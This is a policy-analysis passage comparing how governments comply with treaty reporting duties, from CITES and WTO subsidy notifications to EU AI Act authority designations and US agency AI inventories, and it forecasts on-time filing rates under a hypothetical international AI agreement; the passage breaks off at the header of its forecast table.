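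A third document, the annual report on illegal wildlife trade, also had a low submission rate. The secretariat had received 83 reports for 2021, from 45% of parties, and 65 for 2022, though the 2022 reports had been due only three weeks earlier. CITES says all parties were sent a reminder in August 2021. Governments have since instructed the secretariat to help raise the submission rate, according to CITES's *Annual illegal trade reports*.

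The difference between 92% and 34% probably overstates the effect of the threat. Officials can compile a trade report from permits they have already issued, while the questionnaire asks about laws, quotas and scientific surveys. Wealth also seems to matter more where there is no penalty. CITES found that 23% of the parties that answered the questionnaire had low or medium human development, against 37.5% of all parties. This means about 14 of 69 less developed parties answered (20%), compared with 48 of 115 more developed ones (42%). The threat also worked on poor countries. Seven of the eleven parties warned in 2023 were least developed countries, and all but Somalia filed within the 60 days.

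The rule applies only after three missed years in a row, so a government could avoid suspension indefinitely by filing every third year. Burundi had not filed for 2018 or 2022, and Papua New Guinea and Tanzania had not filed for 2021, but none of them faced suspension. The threat also fails against governments that don't much mind losing the trade or have very little administrative capacity. As of early 2025, Afghanistan had been under suspension since 2013, Grenada since 2016, Djibouti since 2018, and Sao Tome and Principe since 2022.

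A trade ban takes little work for the secretariat but is expensive for exporters, who may have done nothing wrong. It works best where a government could write the report but hasn't made it a priority, because a ban doesn't address weak capacity. In early 2025, the secretariat identified seven more candidates for suspension, including Mali, and proposed limiting the ban to commercial trade.

### Subsidy notifications, where filing can hurt

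Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have much more trade at stake, but their filing record is poor. In practice, they must notify the organisation every two years of subsidies that favour particular firms or industries. The share of members that failed to do so rose from about a quarter in the mid-1990s to around half by the 2010s and has stayed near that level.

Governments have the opposite incentive when reporting subsidies to the WTO from the one they have under CITES. A government that hides its wildlife trade may lose that trade, whereas one that reveals a subsidy helps other countries to challenge it or impose duties on the subsidised goods. Under WTO rules, notifying a subsidy does not imply that it is illegal, but this does little to reassure officials, because the notification still gives rivals the details. Missing the deadline brings no automatic penalty.

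Limited capacity also contributes to the problem, especially for small members whose subsidies may be scattered across ministries and local governments. But large economies with well-staffed trade ministries have also filed late or left out important programmes, so more training would not be enough.

One remedy is to let any WTO member report a subsidy that another has failed to report. In 2011 the United States listed nearly 200 Chinese programmes and about 50 Indian ones. China first notified subsidies by its local governments in 2016, after sustained pressure from several members. Such a list reduces the benefit of not filing, but a rival has to pay for the research and will choose its targets for its own reasons. The United States and others have also proposed penalties for persistent non-filers, such as barring their officials from chairing WTO committees. Many developing countries objected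 that this would punish governments with weak administrations, and members have not adopted the proposal.

### Sending the questions first

The UN human rights committees have tried to make reporting easier through a simplified procedure, in which a government's answers to a committee's questions serve as its report. In 2014 the General Assembly encouraged all the committees to offer this procedure, and their chairs agreed in 2024 to make it the default.

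Filings have fallen, although the procedure should help governments with few officials because they write one document instead of two and know what the committee wants covered. A UN official told the committees' chairs in June 2026 that the procedure had arguably failed in its aim of generating more reports, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026).

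The timing makes this a poor test. The pandemic disrupted both ministries and committees, as one participant pointed out, and a growing backlog gave governments less reason to file. Filings might have fallen further without the simplified procedure. The committees have also used it so differently that it is hard to call it one reform:

- The torture committee, which introduced it, is keeping up. So is the committee on migrant workers.
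- The Human Rights Committee gives states a year to answer its questions, and they miss that deadline.
- The women's rights committee has sent out many sets of questions without receiving reports in return.
- The racial discrimination committee offers it only to states with long overdue reports. Those that file on time feel this penalises them.
- The committee on economic, social and cultural rights prepared to offer it, but never had the resources to start.

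One participant at the June meeting went too far in treating these differences as a natural experiment and concluding that the other committees should scrap the procedure. The committees also differ in their members, staff and number of overdue reports. The torture committee's representative defended the procedure mainly for making discussions with governments more focused, which is a good reason to keep it even if it brings in no extra reports. But the Human Rights Committee's experience suggests that governments still put off a shorter task when the deadline isn't enforced.

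The procedure moves work from governments to the UN. The women's rights committee used to set aside five days per session to prepare questions. ISHR's *At a crossroads* (2026), a joint submission with Amnesty International and other groups, warned that the 2024 agreement could break down because committees were opting out for lack of resources. It put the latest cut in the committees' support staff at 18 posts, or 16%. A reform that saves governments some work can therefore fail if the committees lack the staff to write the questions.

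### Reviewing a state that has not filed

A committee can also schedule a review without waiting for a report. It notifies the government of the date and, if no report arrives, relies on information from UN agencies, campaign groups and other sources. The government then loses the main benefit of not reporting, which is avoiding review, and may prefer to give its own account.

A notice alone is sometimes enough to get a state to file its report, but the UN's overall statistics don't show how often. A useful count would list every notice, record whether the state reported before the review, and compare those states with similar ones that received no notice. Without that comparison, a state that was about to file anyway could be counted as a success.

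The committees carried out only one review without a report in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to the United Nations. Hundreds of reports were outstanding, so the reviews can't have been rare because states were filing on time to avoid them. If the number overdue was still near the 483 of late 2023, each overdue report had about a one in a thousand chance per year of leading to such a review. A finance ministry that knew this would have little reason to make the report a priority.

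The committees' reluctance to review states that haven't filed is understandable. Their staffing formula provides 15 weeks of an officer's time for each week of state reviews, and they should cover 2.5 reports in that week, so one review takes about six weeks of an officer's time. While there is a backlog, reviewing a state that hasn't filed delays the review of one that has. The prospect of being reviewed anyway makes not filing less attractive, but it is credible only if the committees have spare capacity.

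### The eight-year calendar

A fixed calendar would make it routine to review states that have not filed a report. The chairs' proposal would give every state a full review under each treaty once every eight years, with a shorter follow-up halfway through. A government could no longer postpone its review by filing late. It could also plan its reports so that they did not all fall due at once, which would help with overload.

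The best evidence that fixed schedules raise filing rates is the Universal Periodic Review, where a fixed schedule has coincided with almost perfect attendance for most of two decades. But absence is more embarrassing there than before a committee of experts, so the schedule may not be the only cause. Lengthening the reporting interval from four years to eight would also increase the share of states that are up to date without any change in behaviour, because a state that already files every eight years would go from being years overdue to being on time.

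The United Nations says the calendar would require about 118 weeks of committee meetings a year, compared with the 91 that the existing formula provides for 2026 and 2027. If the usual staffing ratio applied to all 27 extra weeks, the committees would need about nine more full-time officers, plus interpreters, translation and travel, a modest expense for a system that covers nearly every country.

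Actual meeting time has fallen. In June 2026, the UN secretariat estimated that with two sessions a year, the average committee would need about 18 years to review all its parties, and the slowest would need 22. A year earlier, the estimated average was 12 years. At the current pace, a fixed calendar would formalise very long gaps between reviews. TB-Net supports the calendar but doubts that the committees could introduce it within their current meeting time without other reforms, such as a shared online platform and more closely aligned procedures.

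Funding a fixed calendar also poses a circular problem, because the General Assembly allots meeting time according to past filings. ISHR argues, correctly, that a fixed calendar would make future needs predictable enough to budget for. But the budget has to come first, because governments would learn to ignore the calendar if a committee announced dates and then cancelled them.

### A fast track for poor and small states

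In March 2026 the disability rights committee began a pilot for first reports from the least developed countries and small island states. Once such a report arrives, the committee schedules its meeting with the government without first requiring a separate round of written answers, and officials know the report won't sit in a queue for years.

The pilot therefore addresses overload and slow review of reports. It does less for governments that can't write a first report, which is the harder problem. It also makes other states wait longer, because each committee has a fixed number of review slots. A small island state whose first report is ten years late could be reviewed before a middle-income country that filed on time.

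It is too soon to know whether the fast track works. A fair test would take the states that qualify and still owe the disability committee a first report, and compare their filing rate for that report with their filing rate for first reports they owe other committees. If filings to the disability committee rose and the others didn't, general improvements in those countries' administrations could not explain the rise. There may be too few states for precise results, but a large effect would be visible.

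### Standing reporting offices

Many governments still assemble a new team of officials from several ministries for each human rights report. The officials return to their usual jobs after submitting it, so the next team has to start again. A standing office keeps the contacts and data between reports, and tracks what the government has done about earlier recommendations. It is meant to deal with the poor coordination and staff turnover that governments often blame for delays.

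In 2022 and 2023 the UN helped 29 states create or strengthen such offices. It also trained officials from more than 100 countries and ran over 300 activities for some 10,000 participants. It counted the overdue reports that arrived in those two years, but did not separate states with a new office from the rest. In June 2026 secretariat staff said they were puzzled that filings had kept falling despite the training. The programme had received as little as 13% of its allotted budget in 2025, so later filings are weak evidence of what it could achieve with proper funding.

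The ozone offices are the strongest evidence for permanent staff, but they have advantages that a human rights office lacks. Each one works on a single treaty, receives outside money and files data that its funder needs. A human rights office has to get information from the police, prisons, schools and hospitals, some of which would prefer not to provide it. Creamer and Simmons found that states with a national human rights institution were much more likely to report on torture, but those institutions are independent watchdogs, not government offices that write reports.

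Most states could afford an office of three or four officials, which could write the reports for every treaty. Even that may strain a very small administration, and a shared regional office might make more sense there. The bigger risk is that a government creates the office, gives it no authority over the ministries and then blames it when reports are late.

### Do penalties drive states out or produce empty reports?

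The CITES record gives little support to opponents of penalties, who fear that governments will leave a treaty rather than be punished over paperwork. The five parties under suspension for missing reports in early 2025 were all still members, including Afghanistan, which had been suspended for more than eleven years. The United Arab Emirates left CITES in 1988 after the convention's members had called for a halt to wildlife trade with it, but that dispute concerned illegal trade in ivory and other products, not late reports. The country rejoined in 1990.

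Leaving would not have helped the suspended states much, because CITES members require equivalent paperwork from countries outside the convention. The Montreal Protocol goes further and bans trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties. These treaties can be strict partly because membership is worth more than the trouble of filing. Strict rules would be riskier in a treaty that offers its members few benefits, although lenient rules don't guarantee that states will stay or take part either. The United States left the Paris Agreement, which has no penalty for late reports, and has twice stayed away from its Universal Periodic Review.

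The risk of empty filings is harder to dismiss, because a government that produces three years of CITES reports in 60 days may well cut corners. Its trading partners' reports can reveal errors, since an export in one country's data should appear as an import in another's, but only if somebody compares them.

The ozone data show that countries can still file embarrassing reports under a strict treaty. By August 2026, six developing countries had filed 2025 figures that put them above their legal limits. Mali reported consumption of hydrofluorocarbons at nearly four times its limit. The Ozone Secretariat also follows up on blank cells. Eight parties left some in their 2024 forms, and all eight either confirmed that the blanks meant zero or sent new forms.

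Some of the later corrections are less reassuring because they put the party just under its limit. Of eight possible breaches left over from the 2024 data, five were resolved when the parties revised or explained their figures. Mozambique lowered its reported consumption of hydrofluorocarbons from 1.18 million to 652,110 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, against a limit of 655,255. Eritrea first reported 17 tonnes more than its limit of 169,249 tonnes, then corrected its figure to 4 tonnes less than the limit.

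These may all be honest corrections. Customs codes are confusing, and an official who receives a query has good reason to check the arithmetic. But the secretariat is much more likely to query a figure above the limit than one below it, so errors that make a country look compliant are less likely to be corrected. A few random checks on parties that appear to comply would show how much this matters.

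## How states have met their first AI reporting and policy duties

European governments have been slow to meet their first AI deadlines, although the European Union's AI Act is binding law with fixed deadlines and the European Commission can take late members to court. By 17 June 2026, ten and a half months after the deadline, nine of the 27 members (33%) had designated both of the national authorities that the act requires, according to a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. By comparison, 66% of the Paris Agreement's parties had filed climate pledges within about eleven months of the 2025 deadline, which carries no penalty.

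### The EU's deadline of 2 August 2025

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves much of its enforcement to national governments. *Article 70*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires each member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, and to choose a single point of contact. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems that are already on sale and can fine companies. Notifying authorities approve the bodies that test certain high-risk systems before sale.

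On 25 June 2025, 38 days before the deadline, Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, reminded governments what they owed. His letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, asked for the names of the authorities, a report on their money and staff, and the national rules on penalties. It also told governments what to send if their law wasn't ready, including the remaining steps and an expected date. The Paris compliance committee asks parties similar questions, but only after they have missed the deadline.

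| Duty on each EU member | Deadline | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| List the bodies that protect fundamental rights | 2 November 2024 | 27 of 27 by June 2026 |
| Designate both kinds of authority | 2 August 2025 | 9 of 27 by June 2026 |
| Report on the authorities' resources | 2 August 2025, then every two years | reports go to the Commission |
| Open a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026, later moved to 2 August 2027 | 1 of 27 in May 2026 |

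A week before the August 2025 deadline, 13 EU members had announced no authorities and 21 had submitted no implementing law, according to Pinto's *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Germany missed the deadline. Portugal also missed it. The Commission was also late and had still not published its promised list of authorities weeks after the deadline, according to ECO News' *Government misses deadline to appoint artificial intelligence regulator* (2025).

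At most six members (22%) finished on time. Nine had finished by June 2026, but Italy, Slovenia and Finland did so through laws that took effect after the deadline, between October 2025 and January 2026. Most members had still not finished in June, so the median delay must exceed ten months.

The Commission's own list of contact points had eight entries in March 2026, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks the national decision as still pending for three of the eight. Only five members appear both on that list and among the tracker's nine: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. The two sources differ partly because they count different things, since a government can name a contact point before it has chosen a notifying authority,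 as Spain did. The list also seems out of date, because it marks Slovenia's decision as pending although Slovenia's law took effect in November 2025.

Denmark is harder to classify. The tracker cites a Danish law that designates both kinds of authority and took effect on the day of the deadline. Yet a year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor. Both could be right if the law does not cover the rules on chatbots and manipulated images that had just begun to apply. Without Denmark, the tracker's count would fall to eight.

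### Why Germany was slower than Malta

Smaller members were more likely to have designated both authorities by June 2026. Eight of the 15 members with fewer than ten million people had done so, compared with one of the 12 larger members, Italy. Wealth does not separate the early members from the late ones. Germany, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Austria and Belgium had not finished, while Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta had.

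With only 27 countries, some of that gap may be due to chance. But large countries tend to have more regulators with a claim to the work, and sometimes regional governments as well, so they have more to negotiate. The Netherlands published a draft law in April 2026 that would divide the job among ten authorities. Germany's cabinet had adopted its draft in February, but both chambers of parliament still had to vote. Germany may have made progress since June, because *Single Point of Contact*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator chosen for the role, describes the country's contact point. The number of regulators can't be the whole explanation, because Ireland gave market surveillance to 15 existing bodies and still finished.

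These figures also exaggerate how bad governments are at sending documents, because the duty to name an authority is partly procedural and partly substantive. A government can name an authority in one email, but the authority needs legal power to inspect and fine companies, and many governments had to pass a law to provide it.

All 27 members had met the duty to list fundamental rights bodies by June 2026, because they could mostly name offices that already existed. Some may have been late. Belgium has listed 20 bodies but has not yet appointed any market surveillance authority.

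### Reports on staff and money

The report on resources is the closest thing in the AI Act to an ordinary treaty report. Each government must describe the money and staff its authorities have and judge whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the information to the European AI Board, where member states' representatives can discuss it and make recommendations.

Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders can't calculate an on-time rate. The rate for complete reports must have been low, because at least 21 members lacked one or both authorities on the day the report was due, and a government can hardly assess the staffing of an authority it has not chosen. Some, such as Spain, which had set up its AI supervisory agency in 2023, could have reported on part of the system.

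The second report is due on 2 August 2027. A member state that designates its authorities that spring would have to submit the report within months, perhaps before they have hired any staff.

Secrecy may make governments more candid about shortages. The act requires permanent staff with in-depth knowledge of AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and companies could be encouraged to ignore a regulator that publicly admitted it had no such people. But secrecy also removes the pressure of journalists seeing which reports are missing. A government that sends nothing will be embarrassed only before the Commission and the other members, several of which are probably in the same position.

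### A deadline that moved

A regulatory sandbox lets companies develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before they sell it. The AI Act originally required every member state to have one running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. This duty calls for a working programme, not just a report, but it shows what can happen to a deadline when most governments are about to miss it.

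Only Spain had a sandbox in operation in August 2025, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), which takes its figures from a law journal article, Ahern's *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). Five other members were building one, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. These figures leave out one member. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had described Denmark's sandbox as operational that May, so the count depends on what qualifies as a sandbox under the act. Spain's was certainly operating, with 12 high-risk systems in it.

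Nine months later there was still only one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The Commission is partly to blame, because it was supposed to issue detailed rules on how sandboxes should work but did not publish even a draft until December 2025, eight months before the deadline. Governments therefore had to design their programmes without those rules.

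In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the act, citing delays in designating national authorities as one reason (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). The Council, where national governments vote, gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The new law moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027 (*Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

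Every member is formally up to date until August 2027 because the deadline was postponed. If the original date had stood and no more sandboxes had opened over the summer, the on-time rate would have been 4%. The on-time rate in August 2027 will reflect an extra year of preparation, so anyone comparing deadlines across agreements should record both the original and final dates.

The same law postponed the act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Late designation was probably a minor cause, since the Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to technical standards that were not ready. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, records that several business groups also asked for more time, while campaign groups and some citizens objected. Still, the governments that were behind on their own duties helped vote the extension through.

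The amended text keeps the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating authorities, so the late members remain in breach. The Commission can start an infringement procedure, which may lead to court and then to fines. This is a much stronger threat than anything in the Paris Agreement. But the procedure is slow, and a government with a bill already before parliament can reasonably expect to pass it before the procedure ends.

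### National strategies since 2018

The EU's earlier request for national AI strategies was not legally binding. In its December 2018 Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, the Commission encouraged every member state to adopt a strategy by mid-2019 that set out planned investment and policies.

About nine of today's 27 members (33%) had a strategy by then. Finland, France, Germany and Sweden had published theirs before the request, so only five of the other 23 (22%) produced one in time. That 22% is no lower than the rate for the binding deadline in 2025, though a strategy is easier to deliver because it usually needs no legislation.

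Most of the others followed fairly soon. The median member published in early 2020, about half a year late, and 20 had a strategy by mid-2021. Ireland, Austria and Italy published theirs later that year, and Belgium in 2022. Romania adopted its strategy in July 2024, five years late, when Croatia still had none.

The 2018 plan set no schedule for revising the strategies. At least nine members had replaced or formally updated theirs by mid-2025, including these seven:

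| Member | First strategy | Next strategy or formal update | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | November 2018 | December 2020 | 2 years 1 month |
| Italy | November 2021 | July 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| Ireland | July 2021 | November 2024 | 3 years 4 months |
| Spain | December 2020 | May 2024 | 3 years 5 months |
| France | March 2018 | November 2021 | 3 years 8 months |
| Czech Republic | May 2019 | July 2024 | 5 years 2 months |
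| Luxembourg | May 2019 | May 2025 | 6 years |

Governments have revised these strategies far more readily than their reports under Resolution 1540, though neither has a due date for updates. One reason is that strategies have a domestic audience. Ministers use them to announce spending and attract companies, and new governments often want their own. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably contributed too, since five of the seven revisions came in 2024 or 2025. Luxembourg, however, kept its 2019 strategy for two and a half years after that release.

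An expiry date seems to help get national AI plans renewed. Italy's first programme covered 2022 to 2024, and the government replaced it in its final year. Estonia has written a series of plans, each for two or three years, and renewed them as they ran out. But both governments chose those dates themselves, and it may just be that governments keen to revise their plans also write shorter ones.

### UNESCO: a voluntary text with a duty to report

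UNESCO's members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. It covers subjects from data protection to education, and states carry it out voluntarily, according to the OECD's entry of the same title in a database of AI policies (2026).

UNESCO's members have less choice about reporting than about adopting the policies. UNESCO's constitution says that each member "shall" report on what it has done about the organisation's recommendations, at times set by the General Conference. Resolution 1540 does the reverse, requiring states to act but only requesting reports. When the AI recommendation passed, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's head, said the organisation would ask its 193 members to report regularly, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

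Members usually report on a UNESCO recommendation every four years, which would make the first AI reports due in time for the General Conference of autumn 2025. UNESCO has no penalty for failing to report, and the response to its older recommendations suggests that participation will be modest. In the late 2010s, fewer than half the members answered its questions about a 1974 recommendation on international education, although the same article of its constitution applied.

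More is known about UNESCO's voluntary readiness assessment, which runs alongside the reports. In it, a government examines its own laws, institutions and skills with UNESCO's help. More than 50 countries, many of them developing, had begun one by 2024, but far fewer had published the results. Chile, Morocco and Senegal were among the first to take part.

These assessments should not count towards a filing rate, because a country can complete one without sending the periodic report. They do give governments help before they report, much as the ozone fund does when it pays for a national office. A government that has finished an assessment has most of the material for its report, so if participating countries file more often than similar countries that did not take part, that would be some evidence that the help works. The evidence would be limited, because governments volunteered for the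 assessments and those that did may have been more likely to file anyway.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024 to countries in and outside Europe, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it.

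Under Article 24, each party "shall" report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter". The report must describe how the party applies the convention to public authorities and how it deals with risks from private companies. The conference will decide the format and procedure.

The first deadline is firm and easy to calculate, but later reports are due only "periodically", so officials have no due date for them until the conference fixes an interval. If it never does, later reports would probably follow the same pattern as the 1540 updates.

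No report is due yet under the convention, which needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. It had not reached five by the end of 2025. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. A fifth ratification on 1 January 2026 would therefore have brought it into force on 1 May 2026, with the first reports due by 1 May 2028. Each further month without a fifth ratification moves that deadline back by a month.

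A state that expects trouble with its report can also postpone ratification, so that it is never counted as late. The first parties will probably be governments that have prepared, so a high on-time rate in the first round might be a poor guide to how later parties will perform.

### US agencies and their AI inventories

The US government's AI reporting rule for its own agencies is a test of compliance in which no one can cite national sovereignty as an excuse. In December 2020, President Trump ordered federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. Congress wrote the requirement into law in December 2022 for five years. All the agencies answer to the same president, and most had little to lose by complying.

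The order gave a council of agency technology chiefs 60 days to write instructions, but the council finished them months late. Agencies then had until spring 2022 to produce their first lists.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho, researchers at Stanford University, checked at the end of that year and reported in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023) that roughly half or more of the agencies had not filed an inventory. Agencies also had a separate duty to publish plans on regulating AI, and 36 of the 41 they examined (88%) had not done so. Using public sources, the researchers could confirm the completion of fewer than 40% of the requirements across two presidential orders and one law.

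A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found almost complete participation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and the other three said they had none. The results differ partly because the Stanford team included many small agencies and relied on public information, whereas the GAO asked the 23 large agencies directly. Agencies had also had another year to report.

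Only five of the 20 lists had complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as omitting whether a system was in operation or still planned. The GAO later checked two cybersecurity entries in the homeland security department's list and found that one wasn't AI. So within two years the main problem for large agencies had changed from missing lists to unreliable ones.

The inventories then became longer. For 2024, 37 agencies initially reported more than 1,700 uses of AI. At 11 agencies that the GAO studied, the total rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Some of that increase is real growth, but some must come from clearer instructions from the White House budget office, which had told agencies in 2024 to identify uses that could affect people's safety or rights. The inventories are therefore a poor guide to how fast the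 government adopted AI.

President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, but new instructions that April kept the agencies' duty to publish an annual AI inventory. A government shutdown then disrupted work on the 2025 inventories, and many large agencies published them late, in early 2026. Unless Congress renews the legal requirement, it will lapse around the start of 2028, and the inventories will again depend on the White House alone.

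Repeated audits probably explain some of the improvement. The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in its 2023 report and follows up on them publicly. An international secretariat rarely has the access that the GAO has, and it has no equivalent of a congressional committee that can summon the official responsible.

### Military systems and frontier models

All of these duties exempt military or national security work, the subjects that governments guard most closely. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence and lets parties leave out activities that protect national security. The US requires civilian departments to publish inventories, but not the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies.

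The most capable models mostly fall outside the national duties too. In the EU, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so delays in Berlin or Paris do not hold up reports on them. A national report on such models would also depend on what the developers told the government, and they publish much of their safety information voluntarily.

The delays therefore happened where filing carried little risk and governments had little strategic reason to wait, whereas such reasons may have affected climate pledges. Belgium reveals no secret by naming a regulator, and Germany gains no advantage over a rival by waiting. Most of the governments are also rich, so the EU figures can't separate weak capacity from low priority as a global sample might. In this record, only UNESCO's assessments include many poorer countries.

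If reporting duties covered military or frontier AI, a government with something to hide would have more reason to file late or vaguely, as members of the World Trade Organization do with subsidies. But its rivals would also read those filings far more closely than anyone has read the list of EU contact points.

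## What the record predicts for an AI agreement

Suppose 60 governments agreed to report on AI every year and to renew a national AI policy every two years. Judging by actual filing rates under other agreements, about 23 would file their first report on time and about 47 within 18 months. Only about seven would renew their policies by the deadline.

The forecast covers the on-time rate, the share of parties that have filed by 18 months after a deadline, and the information value of the reports, meaning the share of parties that send a complete report with checkable details.

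### What governments and others have proposed

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact: human control, independent checks on developers, public benefit, and making sure governments and the public know about the risks. That last aim calls for developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly. The reporting duty would therefore fall mainly on companies, and the announcement mentions no regular report from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

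Two months earlier, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

On 9 November nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), they committed themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations in a standard format. On incidents, they said only that they saw value in exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Stanciuc (2026)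 reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA said the initiative lacks teeth. That criticism is fair about reporting, because the declaration sets no deadline for reports.

*AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Palacio, 2026), by a former Spanish foreign minister, comes closest to proposing Paris-style AI pledges. Palacio wants governments to make commitments and update them regularly, as they do under the climate treaty, but does not say how often. The agreement would also include mandatory incident reporting and the kind of verification used in nuclear treaties.

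Some proposals would put more of the duty on states. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, suggest that UN members agree on minimum standards for documentation and disclosure, although the UN dialogue they hope to use is not a forum for negotiating treaties. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the IDAIS series of meetings between scientists, calls for an international body to make sure states adopt model registration and disclosure, and suggests that countries that don't comply could lose access to markets.

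The Council of Europe's convention already requires its parties to report, but their reports may contain little about the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the convention gives states no obligations specific to general-purpose AI.

### The invented agreement

The 60 parties are mostly rich and middle-income states and include the United States, China and all 27 EU members. Each must send its own documents by a fixed calendar date. The yearly report covers AI laws, the most capable systems that companies develop in the country, and serious incidents. A committee can write to late parties but cannot punish or name them, and no fund pays for reporting staff. These terms resemble the Paris Agreement's and are about as strict as current proposals seem likely to become.

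The closest precedents for a first report under an AI agreement are the first climate transparency reports (BTRs) and the first reports under Resolution 1540. In both cases, governments were asked to describe their own laws or actions by a common date. The on-time rate was 60% for BTRs and 26% for Resolution 1540 reports. After about 18 months, 88% of the bound parties had completed their BTRs and 68% of UN members had filed under Resolution 1540.

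The torture convention is a weaker match because its figures combine first and later reports and its deadlines depend on when each state joined. Under 4% of its reports arrived on time, and including the convention would lower the comparison cases' average on-time rate from 43% to 30%.

For later yearly reports, the closest cases are the Biological Weapons Convention's returns, which 50–60% of parties file each year, and the Arms Trade Treaty's annual reports, which about 60% filed in the early 2020s. Those figures include late filings, so they serve as estimates of the 18-month rate. Among first reports, the number that arrived on time was between 39% (Resolution 1540) and 68% (BTRs) of the number filed by the 18-month mark. Applying the lower share to 50% and the higher one to 60% gives an estimated on-time rate of 19% to 41% for later reports.

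Climate pledges are the obvious comparison for policy updates. In the 2020 round, about 2% of parties met the deadline and about 59% had filed 18 months later. In the 2025 round, the figures were about 9% and 79%. The EU also asked its members for national AI strategies, and 22% of the 23 that had none when asked produced one by the deadline.

This forecast leaves out some of the best-known figures in the record. It excludes the Montreal Protocol's on-time rates of over 80% because they depend on funded offices and a public list of late parties, which the hypothetical agreement lacks. It also excludes updates under Resolution 1540, which have almost stopped, because they have no due date.

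### Adjusting for AI

A smaller and richer membership should reduce the number of states that never file. Under Resolution 1540, the least developed countries are much more likely than other UN members to have never reported. This justifies adding five percentage points to each 18-month rate. The on-time rates should not be raised, because the EU's members are rich, yet at most six of the 27 met their AI deadline in 2025.

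Public attention may help more with punctuality. Governments submitted climate pledges in bunches before summits, and a G20 or AI summit could have the same effect if the deadline fell just before it. But attention can also lead a government to hold back its policy until it has something impressive to announce. Adding five percentage points to each on-time rate for public attention seems reasonable. Digital filing warrants no increase, because on-time reporting of ozone data fell while the online system spread.

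The need for company data will slow the first report. According to Camelli and de Mooij, a small number of technology companies control the vast majority of advanced AI capabilities, data and computing power. Many governments would need a new law to get information from these companies. Hoxtell explains in a policy brief that the Council of Europe's convention lets each party decide whether and how to apply its obligations to private companies.

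Some laws already require companies to report, but not always to the government that would have to write the national report. California's law requires companies to send reports of critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, according to METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Federal officials would have to get them from that office. French or German officials might likewise have to ask the European Commission for company reports. These problems lower the predicted on-time rate for first reports by five percentage points. The effect should be smaller for later reports because the laws and contacts will already exist.

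Secrecy and rivalry lower every rate by another five points. At the World Trade Organization, where reporting a subsidy can help competitors, around half the members fail to report. The deduction is small because secrecy may affect what governments write more than whether they file. They can leave out military systems and send the rest, or file confidentially. The notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), point out that confidentiality rules have not stopped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from publishing regular, detailed reports.

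The two-year interval will make policy updates harder. The seven EU members with known revision dates all took more than two years to replace or update their first AI strategy, and only four did so within three and a half years. They had no deadline, and having one would presumably speed up revisions, but two years is still much shorter than the five-year climate cycle. This lowers the 18-month rate by a further ten points, while the on-time rate is already too low to fall much further.

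### The forecast

The central forecast is the midpoint of the comparison cases, with both the downward and upward adjustments applied. The bottom of each range is the lowest case with only the downward adjustment, and the top is the highest case with only the upward one.

| Document and date | Comparison cases | Midpoint | Up | Down | Forecast and range | Parties out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
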